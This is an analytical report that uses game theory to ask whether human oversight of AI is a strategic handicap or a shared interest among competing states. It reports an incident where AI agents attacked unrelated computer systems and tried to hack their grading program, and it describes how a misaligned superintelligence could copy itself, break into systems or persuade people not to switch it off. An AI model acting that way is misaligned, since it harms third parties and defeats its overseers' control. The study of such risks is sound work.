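# Is human oversight of AI a strategic handicap or a shared national interest?

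## The dispute and the games used to describe it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practical ability of people to approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. It takes time, because a person has to review a decision when the system could already have acted. States that compete over AI therefore have to choose how much oversight to keep. Some officials and scholars regard it as a strategic handicap that a less careful rival will exploit. Others hold that every state, including rivals, has its own reasons to keep people in charge.

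The handicap argument starts from speed. Suppose two states have equally good AI systems and only one waits for human approval. The state that does not wait acts sooner in battle and finishes more experiments in the laboratory, and a small lead in AI research may grow because better AI helps to build better AI. If its rival goes ahead, a careful state still faces the danger and also loses the race. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, made the argument officially in an AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026). He wrote that "Speed wins" and judged the danger of moving too slowly greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also counted barriers to testing and evaluation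 among the Department's "operational risks". The memorandum deals with how fast the Department adopts AI and does not discuss who approves a strike, but the same reasoning applies to any check that takes time.

The argument for a shared interest is that if a state removes human oversight and its AI stops obeying, that state is among the first victims and can no longer use whatever it gained by moving faster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the loss of control over superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) as a public harm that threatens both the developer and its rivals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further, arguing that capabilities in a race grow faster than anyone can verify their safety, so the winner will probably deploy an unsafe system, and the expected value of winning becomes "negative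 even for the victor". That conclusion holds only if disaster is likely enough and the loss is large enough, and people who accept the mechanism can still disagree about both.

### Oversight, autonomy and loss of control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk, and judges their work by how much the likelihood and severity of harm fall. Putting a person at a screen is not enough, because the overseer must understand the system well enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it.

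How much human oversight slows a system depends on the person's role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from a human on the loop, who watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Approving each decision is the "strongest and slowest" arrangement, and under a heavy workload it turns into rubber-stamping. Watching for exceptions keeps more of the speed but relies on vigilance, which fades. Periodic review can handle any volume but catches harm to individuals late. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) concludes that a system can have a human in every decision and still lack oversight if that person only signs off. Requiring such sign-offs may therefore slow a state a great deal without protecting anyone, while a working stop button may slow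 it rather little.

Autonomy is the range of actions an AI system can take without a person's prior approval. It is compatible with oversight as long as someone can still intervene in time. A state loosens oversight when it lets AI act or develop with less human checking to gain speed. It shows restraint when it keeps oversight even though loosening it would be faster. The games below simplify policy to a choice between these two, but real policies lie in between.

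Loss of control has no settled definition. The most useful one for a question about states is that an AI system acts against the wishes of those who deployed it, and they cannot reliably stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition for emergency planning. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares existing definitions and proposes three degrees. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human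 extinction. The degree matters to the strategic argument because extinction would destroy every rival state, whereas a deviation may hurt only the state whose system went wrong.

A commonly suspected cause of losing control of AI is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In a harmless example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Stix and colleagues also count ordinary malfunctions as a possible trigger, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI having gained it.

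### Three kinds of restraint

The debate runs together three policies that differ in what a state gives up and in what can go wrong.

Keeping humans in military decisions means that a person approves, or can halt, a strike, an interception or a launch. The delay may be seconds or hours. The choice recurs with every engagement. A failure first harms the soldiers and civilians within reach of the weapon, but the harm can spread if the other side mistakes an accident for an attack.

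Human oversight of AI that develops AI means that people review the experiments, code and training runs through which one system helps build its successor. A laboratory that skips review saves a little time at each step, and the better system that results may speed up the next round. A flaw can also pass from one system to its successor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AI research and critical infrastructure among the sensitive places to deploy AI, and warns that deployers may come under pressure to cut safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

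Not building superintelligence is a larger sacrifice than the other two policies, which only add a check to a system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on its development until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

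A government can mix these policies. It might require a human decision for every nuclear launch, let AI agents run its AI research with almost no human review, and reject any limit on superintelligence. If two states agree on human control of nuclear launches, that is therefore only weak evidence that they could agree on oversight of AI research.

Most formal models of the rivalry concern superintelligence or the general pace of development. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose whether to race or pause. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing a baseline or an accelerated path to AI that can substitute for people at most mental work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that set their speed from moment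 to moment, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. None of these models includes human oversight as a variable, but they can be adapted by replacing the choice to accelerate with the choice to loosen oversight. The extra chance of coming first by accelerating alone then becomes the speed advantage of loosening oversight, and the cost of an uncontrolled system becomes the expected harm from loss of control. The gap between the first and second prize is still the winner's advantage.

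The games best describe oversight in AI research, where haste and thin review tend to go together. They fit military use less well, because all three models assume that a disaster harms both sides, while the malfunction of a single weapon may harm mainly its owner. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. also assume that caution slows a state down. Gaube et al. point out that human and machine together sometimes perform better than either alone. In such tasks, loosening oversight would bring no advantage to weigh against the risk.

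### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest game, two states each choose restraint or loosening without knowing what the other has chosen. Each state has four possible payoffs, which have conventional names. The reward (R) is what a state gets when both choose restraint. The temptation (T) is what it gets by loosening while the other chooses restraint. The punishment (P) is what it gets when both loosen, and the sucker's payoff (S) is what it gets by choosing restraint while the other loosens. The payoffs include everything the leaders care about, so T and P are already lowered by any risk of losing control.

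A state's best reply is the choice that gives it the most, given what the other state does. A dominant strategy is the best reply to everything the other state might do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone, and it can be bad for both.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later gave it its name. The police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent. With 4 for the best result and 1 for the worst, and with State A's payoff first in each cell, the game between two states looks like this:

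| Prisoner's dilemma | B: restraint | B: loosening |
|---|---|---|
| **A: restraint** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A: loosening** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from loosening. If B loosens, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from loosening. Loosening is therefore A's dominant strategy, and B's too, because the payoffs are symmetric. Both end up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint.

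The assurance game goes back to a story told by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, made a standard tool for thinking about states. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, and then all eat well. If one man leaves to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. Each hunter would most like to share the stag. Next comes the rabbit caught while the others wait, then a general chase after rabbits, and last of all to stand at his post while another man runs off. For the two states, this order changes a single pair of numbers, because R and T trade places:

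| Assurance game | B: restraint | B: loosening |
|---|---|---|
| **A: restraint** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A: loosening** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best reply to restraint is restraint (4 against 3), and its best reply to loosening is still loosening (2 against 1), so neither strategy is dominant. Mutual restraint and mutual loosening are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint. They may still fail to reach it. In the stag hunt, a hunter may doubt that his neighbour understands the situation or can control himself when he sees a rabbit, and Jervis observed that voicing such a doubt makes the others more likely to abandon the hunt.

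Other orderings also come up in arguments about AI. In a harmony game, each side does best by choosing restraint, whatever the other does. This happens when loosening is so likely to end in disaster for the state that does it that its leaders would decline even if a rival were rushing ahead. In deadlock, both sides prefer mutual loosening to mutual restraint, so there is nothing to negotiate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure within each round. A player gets 2.4 for being unsafe while the other is safe, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe, and 0.6 for being safe while the other is unsafe. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding ruin, so mutual safety is better once the risk of ruin exceeds about 13 percent.

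In chicken, the worst result is for both sides to loosen oversight, and each wants the other to give way. Jervis noted that the game shifts to chicken when a breakdown becomes so harmful that both sides rank it last. A shared fear of catastrophe is therefore not enough to create an assurance game. It can just as well reward the state that convinces its rival it will never back down.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to loosening | Equilibria |
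|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Loosening | Loosening | Both loosen |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Restraint | Loosening | Both restrain, or both loosen |
| Harmony game | R > T and S > P | Restraint | Restraint | Both restrain |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Loosening | Loosening | Both loosen |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Loosening | Restraint | One restrains, the other loosens |

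The table leaves out equilibria in which the players choose at random. In 1966, Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer classified games of this size by the order of their payoffs. Oye called theirs the definitive classification in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985).

### The security dilemma

Jervis wanted to explain why states that are content with what they have still arm against one another. Part of his answer was the security dilemma, in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also threaten any country with a coast. Hunters in a stag hunt don't have this problem, and they don't have to worry, as states do, that a satisfied partner will later have new leaders and new aims.

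Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because a system that finds software flaws can help a defender repair them or an intruder exploit them.

Jervis also gave an example of how leaving out one cell of the matrix can decide an analyst's answer. In 1903 a British army memorandum assessed a proposed railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the effects would cancel out, and Britain would be no worse off apart from the wasted money. The memorandum recommended building the railway. It left out the case in which neither side built, and Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the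 result. An argument for loosening oversight has the same gap if it compares only "they loosen and we do not" with "both of us loosen", because it omits the case in which neither side loosens.

### What follows from the label

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a promise of restraint has no effect without enforcement. Each side would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it, so better information about the rival does not help. The payoffs have to change, for instance through a penalty for loosening oversight. Repeating the game can partly change them, because a state that cheats may lose the other's cooperation later. Jervis held that a prisoner's dilemma without a fixed end can be analysed much like a stag hunt.

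In an assurance game, keeping a promise of restraint serves a state's own interest if its rival does the same, so confidence in the rival may be enough to sustain restraint. The confidence needed depends on the stakes. If the numbers in the assurance matrix are amounts rather than ranks, and *q* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, then restraint is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) and loosening is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Restraint is therefore the better choice when *q* exceeds one half, which is the required trust. If the sucker's payoff falls from 1 to −5, because the state that comes second can expect subjugation, the required trust rises to seven eighths, even though both sides still like mutual restraint best. Jervis gave the example of a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day, and who is likely to take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and has a high level of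 trust in his companions.

Inspection helps under these conditions because it raises *q* and warns a state if the other side changes course. Jervis cautioned, though, that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee the other side's later intentions. In chicken, reassurance can backfire, because a state that shows how much it fears both sides loosening oversight invites its rival to loosen first. In a harmony game, a state should keep oversight without waiting for a treaty.

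Much of the disagreement about AI therefore comes down to how leaders rank T against R, and writers often assume that ranking. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI systems, presents a negotiation over autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. Its narrator, a defence minister, reports that parliament and the public fear the country will either fall behind or "unleash technology we cannot control". The minister still calls accelerating while the rival holds back "my best outcome". The same negotiation would be an assurance game if the fear of losing control led the minister to rank mutual limits first, holding back alone remained the worst outcome, and the rival ranked the outcomes the same way.

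## The argument that oversight puts a state behind

People who call human oversight a handicap usually start from a general case for racing to build the most powerful AI, and treat oversight as one of the things that slow a racer down. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Oversight slows the development or use of AI.
2. Speed raises a state's chance of winning, which here means reaching the most powerful AI first.
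3. Winning is worth a great deal, and losing is intolerable.
4. The rival will not hold back.
5. A state that shows restraint therefore does worse than one that loosens oversight, whatever the rival does.

If the rival is certain to loosen oversight, it follows only that loosening is the best reply to loosening, which is true in an assurance game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the claim that a state should loosen oversight "whatever the rival does" also covers a rival that keeps it. For that case, an advocate has to show that a state gains by loosening alone (that T is greater than R), which depends on how much oversight slows a state down, how much speed helps and how large the prize is.

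### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, under the heading *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expected superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and thought China had a clear path to competing once its leaders recognized the technology's importance. That year Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote both men as advocates of a race.

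US officials took up the idea. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Hegseth's 2026 memorandum applied the same reasoning to the adoption of military AI.

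According to Roussel and colleagues, analyst James Pethokoukis warned in the American Enterprise Institute's reply to the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* that stopping alone would help China, "delay innovation" and "empower bureaucracies", and he pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Pethokoukis held the same view a year later, when he attributed the calls for a permanent ban to an aversion to risk and disruption in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026). When Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that the bill would give China a strategic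 advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks".

These last objections are to a ban, which a person can oppose while supporting oversight. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (Castro, 2025) rejects prohibition but recommends "strong oversight", with incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. Evidence that a ban would make a state lose the race is therefore little help in judging how far an audit would set it back.

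A few writers attack oversight itself, and some of them acknowledge the danger of AI. Washington Examiner's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* calls AI "a technology that can easily get out of control" but argues that America can no longer risk preventive restraints or licensing, because every American delay helps Xi Jinping and America would not regain lost sovereignty "in our lifetimes". Others treat adopting AI and building superintelligence as separate questions. Beall (2025), testifying to a committee of the US House of Representatives, wanted to cut the time it takes to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers from months or years to days. But he said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and he was open to a narrow deal with China if both sides could verify it.

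### What loosening oversight buys

How tempting it is for a state to loosen oversight alone depends on how much doing so raises its chance of winning (the speed advantage) and on the gap between the first and second prize (the winner's advantage).

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equally capable states each have a 50 percent chance of winning if both race or neither does. A state that races lowers its safety level *s* from 1 to 0.85 and receives a boost *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* is technological uncertainty. The higher *σ* is, the less a given edge in capability affects who wins. If only one state races, its chance of winning rises to 1/(1 + e^(−*B*)). With *σ* at 0.1, the boost is 1.5 and the chance is 82 percent, a speed advantage of 32 percentage points. With *σ* at 0.2, the chance is 68 percent and the speed advantage is 18 points.

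A safe win is worth 1 in the model and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If disasters are left out for the moment, the gain from loosening alone is simply the speed advantage multiplied by *W*:

| Gain from loosening alone, disasters left out | *W* = 1 (winner takes all) | *W* = 0.7 | *W* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed advantage of 32 points | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Speed advantage of 18 points | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

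If both states loosen oversight, their boosts cancel out and each again wins half the time. Without any risk of disaster, loosening would therefore be the dominant strategy, and neither state would be worse off if both did it. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if loosening adds some danger, and it stops being one if the danger is great enough.

The table shows how the two quantities combine, but it doesn't measure how much oversight slows a state down. Roussel and colleagues chose 0.85 to represent a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and the same number also determines how much speed a state gains. Their model therefore cannot represent a safety measure that takes little time, or carelessness that saves no time. In practice, the delay varies with the kind of oversight and the field.

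Oversight may also save time by catching failures that would set a state back more than the delay would. Amodei, who called for military superiority in 2024, now emphasises those failures. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, so the incident is better evidence of a risk than of time lost. But Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of that size would far outweigh some months of checking.

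Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a more general reason why racing can defeat its own purpose. In a simple model they borrow from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer is safe as long as its systems stay below the level of capability it knows how to handle. Tests can show that a system is about to cross that line, but this is of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each generation of systems. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long before the next generation replaces it.

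Advocates of racing answer that slowing development also slows safety research, because researchers learn most from the most capable systems and can use them to do some of the research. Amodei accepts that this was once a good objection. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to a significant degree. But he considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the objection is much weaker now than when Aschenbrenner wrote.

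### How long a lead lasts

Moving faster helps a state only if its lead lasts long enough to be used. The best evidence in favor of racing is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Amodei writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. If such gains compound, a lead of a few months could grow.

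Several factors can erode a leader's advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A follower can also train its own system on the answers of the leader's system (distillation) or steal the leader's model. On a scale of five security levels, where the highest means protection against the best-resourced states, observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025. A state that sees itself falling hopelessly behind may also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

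Followers may even benefit from waiting. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes a "second-mover advantage" in which Chinese firms build on advanced American models and make them far more efficient. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy based on this. Under it, China accepts that its models will lag, uses smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five, and tries to win by putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner.

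Fast followers weaken the argument against oversight because a careful state that comes second can catch up, but they also strengthen it because a leader that slows down has a smaller lead to lose. Which effect is larger depends on how the follower keeps up. A rival that mostly copies will slow down when the leader does and can hardly overtake it by copying, while a rival with strong research of its own can pull ahead. Chinese laboratories do some of both, so the presence of fast followers does not clearly favor either side of the debate.

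The two countries may also not be in the same race. In testimony of April 2026, published as Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. If computing power and AGI were all that mattered, he said, the United States would hold the decisive advantage, but China was pursuing a different approach. CFR's *China, the United States, and the AI Race* describes that approach as a plan to spread AI quickly through all of industry. Even writers who want America to win sometimes mean this kind of contest. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) warns that Beijing is competing to scale its technology cheaply rather than to develop the best, and American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* calls for the United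 States to win the race for global adoption. The first to arrive does not take everything in such a race, so the time a laboratory spends reviewing a training run matters less, while slow approvals in factories and offices could matter more.

### Whether the prize is decisive

Advocates of racing usually assume that the winner would gain a very large advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The third premise is strongest if superintelligence would bring such an advantage, and weak if it would bring only a richer economy and somewhat better weapons.

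Katzke and Futerman identify three conditions that would have to hold for winning an AI race to give a state decisive military superiority. The jump in military capability would have to be very fast or sudden, since rivals could otherwise keep rough parity through their own projects. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to dominate. And the leader would have to finish before its rivals intervened. These conditions would make winning more valuable, but they would also make the race more dangerous. A system that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces would be an existential threat to its own makers if they lost control of it, and Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is most likely when capability grows very rapidly. It is therefore hard for a state to justify racing by claiming both that winning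 would be decisive and that the danger is modest.

History gives some reason to expect a slower course. In *Engines of Power* (2023), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied general-purpose technologies such as electricity. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they found that a state is rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which have to be manufactured. Progress in robotics was comparatively slow as of 2025, and faster progress would weaken this part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case.

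Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state may need a large lead in AI to dominate its rivals. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Racers tend to assume instead that the first state to cross some threshold can dominate every state below it. If there is no such threshold, a small lead would achieve little, and skipping reviews would have to save enough time to produce a very long lead. Racers reply that an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, could produce such a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the same explosion makes loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage.

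### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum combine their objections in four payoff matrices. They start with the racers' own view, then change one number, or one pair of equal numbers, at a time. Their "racing" corresponds to "loosening" in this report.

| Stage of the argument | Race alone (T) | Neither races (R) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) | Game |
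|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than racers admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The lead may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation reduces the dangers | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a mutual race because they see several separate routes to catastrophe. Misaligned AI could seize power. People in control of an obedient AI could use it to dominate everyone else. A state could start a war to stop its rival from finishing first. A series of disruptions could bring down social institutions, or people could gradually hand over power to AI because competition rewards it. Solving alignment would remove only the first danger. Addressing the others would require laws, treaties and institutional changes, which take more time than a race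 leaves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect AI to unsettle nuclear deterrence by helping to locate hidden missiles and submarines, multiplying autonomous weapons and shortening the time for decisions.

All this leaves the incentive to race in place. Lowering P from 2 to 1 makes a mutual race worse, but each state still does better by racing. Reducing T to 3, on the ground that the lead may not be decisive, makes racing only as good as holding back if the rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is strictly correct. But racing is still better if the rival races, so a leader with any doubt that the rival will hold back would race.

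The result therefore depends on raising R from 3 to 5, on the grounds that states which cooperate can reduce the dangers together. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice once the probability that the rival will show restraint exceeds one third, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the payoffs should carry much weight. A state that doubts rivals can cooperate will not accept a value of 5 for R. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat loss of control as a reason why a state racing alone might fail to gain the advantage it seeks, but they do not subtract the harm that loss of control would do to that state. If they had, T would have fallen below 3, and the game would also have become an assurance game, even without any benefit from cooperation.

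### The racers' reply

The most serious reply is that if a rival will race no matter what, most of the dangers exist whatever a state does. By racing too, the state adds a little to the risk but greatly reduces its chance of being dominated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that a state can be certain its rival will race regardless, and they take no position on what it should do if it were certain. A state that races also convinces its rival that racing is necessary, so acting on the prediction can make it come true.

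In July 2025 they could still argue that no race to AGI was under way. Governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. In September, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the speech that Pethokoukis would cite. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) called it the first time that a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. The speech came before the *Statement on Superintelligence* (Roussel and colleagues have the order reversed), so it does not show how China responds when others propose restraint. Wu was also describing a company's plan, not a government's, and a company can aim for superintelligence and keep people in charge of the work. The speech shows ambition, but the racing argument needs evidence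 that China will loosen oversight.

Mutual fear may still be enough to keep the United States and China from slowing AI development. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe a prisoner's dilemma in which Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears falling further behind. They conclude that the two could still work together to contain cyber incidents caused by AI, because this doesn't require either side to slow down or trust the other.

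Some advocates of racing answer the worry about safety by saying that a lead gives a state room to be cautious. Aschenbrenner considered a tight race the most dangerous situation, and wanted the democracies to have a "healthy lead" that would give them a margin for error. Anthropic made a similar case in 2026, hoping for a "commanding lead" by 2028 that would spare the democracies a neck-and-neck race with China. This is a good reason to want a lead but not to loosen oversight, because the lead helps only if the state that has it uses some of it to be careful. Anthropic favours export controls on technology, action against distillation and the export of American AI, none of which requires a laboratory to check its own systems less.

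Amodei's position in September 2026 follows the same logic. He wants companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities and believes they can do so without giving up America's lead if they coordinate. Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, which was to admit outside evaluators with access much like that of employees. Limits on the pace of progress are to come through agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. Even a company that thinks the danger is urgent has therefore promised to act alone only where doing so slows it little, and has made larger slowdowns depend on what others do.

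Others accept a high risk and would race anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes a 2026 social media post by Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Ash also thought a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. The essay says he thought an agreement not to build superintelligence would make sense only if the probability of doom were "well north of 50%", a figure it disputes. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, calls on the free world to win the race and to avert existential risks that "remain for any winner". Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer a strategy that depends less on who wins. Their paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advises the United States to become more resilient and prepare for hostile uses of AI, whatever the pace of development.

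### What the argument cannot do without

The conclusion does not need the premise about the rival. If a state gains by loosening oversight alone, it should do so whether or not its rival does, and Beijing's intentions don't matter. Yet many advocates of racing rest their case on China's determination. That supports a more limited claim, that a state should loosen oversight if it expects its rival to do so, which no longer applies once the rival can give credible assurances that it will maintain oversight.

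The argument depends on both how much oversight slows a state down and how large an advantage the first state to arrive has, because the gain from loosening oversight unilaterally is the product of the two. If audits and human review take almost no time, or if the second state to arrive soon catches up, a state gains little from loosening oversight, even when the other factor is large.

The fear of losing an AI race undermines some kinds of restraint more than others. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares building superintelligence with a pause in which nobody builds it. If both sides pause, nobody loses the race, so the fear of losing gives a state no reason to break a pause that its rival is keeping. Two states that keep people in charge of AI, however, still compete, though more carefully, and one of them still comes second. The fear of losing therefore gives each a reason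 to loosen oversight even if the other does not. In this respect, mutual oversight is harder to sustain than a mutual pause, although it requires a smaller sacrifice.

The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that the harm a state risks to itself by loosening oversight is smaller than the gain. In the most favourable case in the table above, the gain is about a third of the value of winning. An advocate who grants that AI can get out of control has to show that the expected damage at home from the state's own system is less than this gain, rather than only pointing to China.

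## Who is harmed when control is lost

When a state loosens oversight of its AI, the harm it risks to itself depends on how likely the AI is to get out of control and who suffers if it does. The harm can fall mainly on that state, mainly on outsiders, or on everyone. Governments have very different reasons to be careful in each case.

### The deployer, outsiders or everyone

If an autonomous weapon fails in battle, it harms its owner's soldiers first. If a ministry's AI agent lets an intruder into the ministry's files, that ministry's government suffers most of the damage. A government therefore has a selfish reason to prevent such accidents, even without a treaty. Its rival has no reason to help prevent them and may even welcome them.

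Other accidents mostly hurt people who had no say in the decision. When OpenAI agents attacked unrelated computer systems, the harm fell on other people, which economists call an externality. A state that gets the whole benefit of speed and bears little of the harm will take more risk than is good for both states together. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes, the psychologist Robyn Dawes stressed that dilemmas of this kind persist even when everyone understands the harm, unless someone can enforce a better outcome. Within a country, courts and regulators can make a careless company pay for the harm it causes, but nobody can reliably do that to a great power.

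Losing control of superintelligence could harm everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a misaligned system could copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems or persuade people not to switch it off. Even without being hostile, it could ruin people by using up resources they need. Borders would offer little protection, so no state has an interest in a rival losing control of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues infer that states have reason to share what they learn about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The incentive to share is weaker if the knowledge would also make the rival's system more capable.

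The incentives to loosen oversight depend on who is harmed when control is lost, as a simple example shows. Suppose two rival states each get a payoff of zero if neither loosens oversight. If only one loosens, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both loosen, these effects cancel out. Loosening also brings an expected harm of 15 to whoever suffers when control is lost.

| Who bears the harm | Loosen alone (T) | Both restrain (R) | Both loosen (P) | Restrain alone (S) | Game |
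|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | −5 | 0 | −15 | −10 | Harmony game |
| The other state | 10 | 0 | −15 | −25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Everyone, in one common disaster | −5 | 0 | −15 | −25 | Assurance game |

A state that would suffer from its own AI accident does not loosen oversight alone, because it would lose 15 to gain 10. This is true whether or not the accident also hurts its rival. But if the accident does hurt the rival, a rival that kept its oversight gets −25 instead of −10, because it loses the race and may also suffer the disaster. Trust therefore matters more when an accident would harm both states than when it would harm only the state that caused it.

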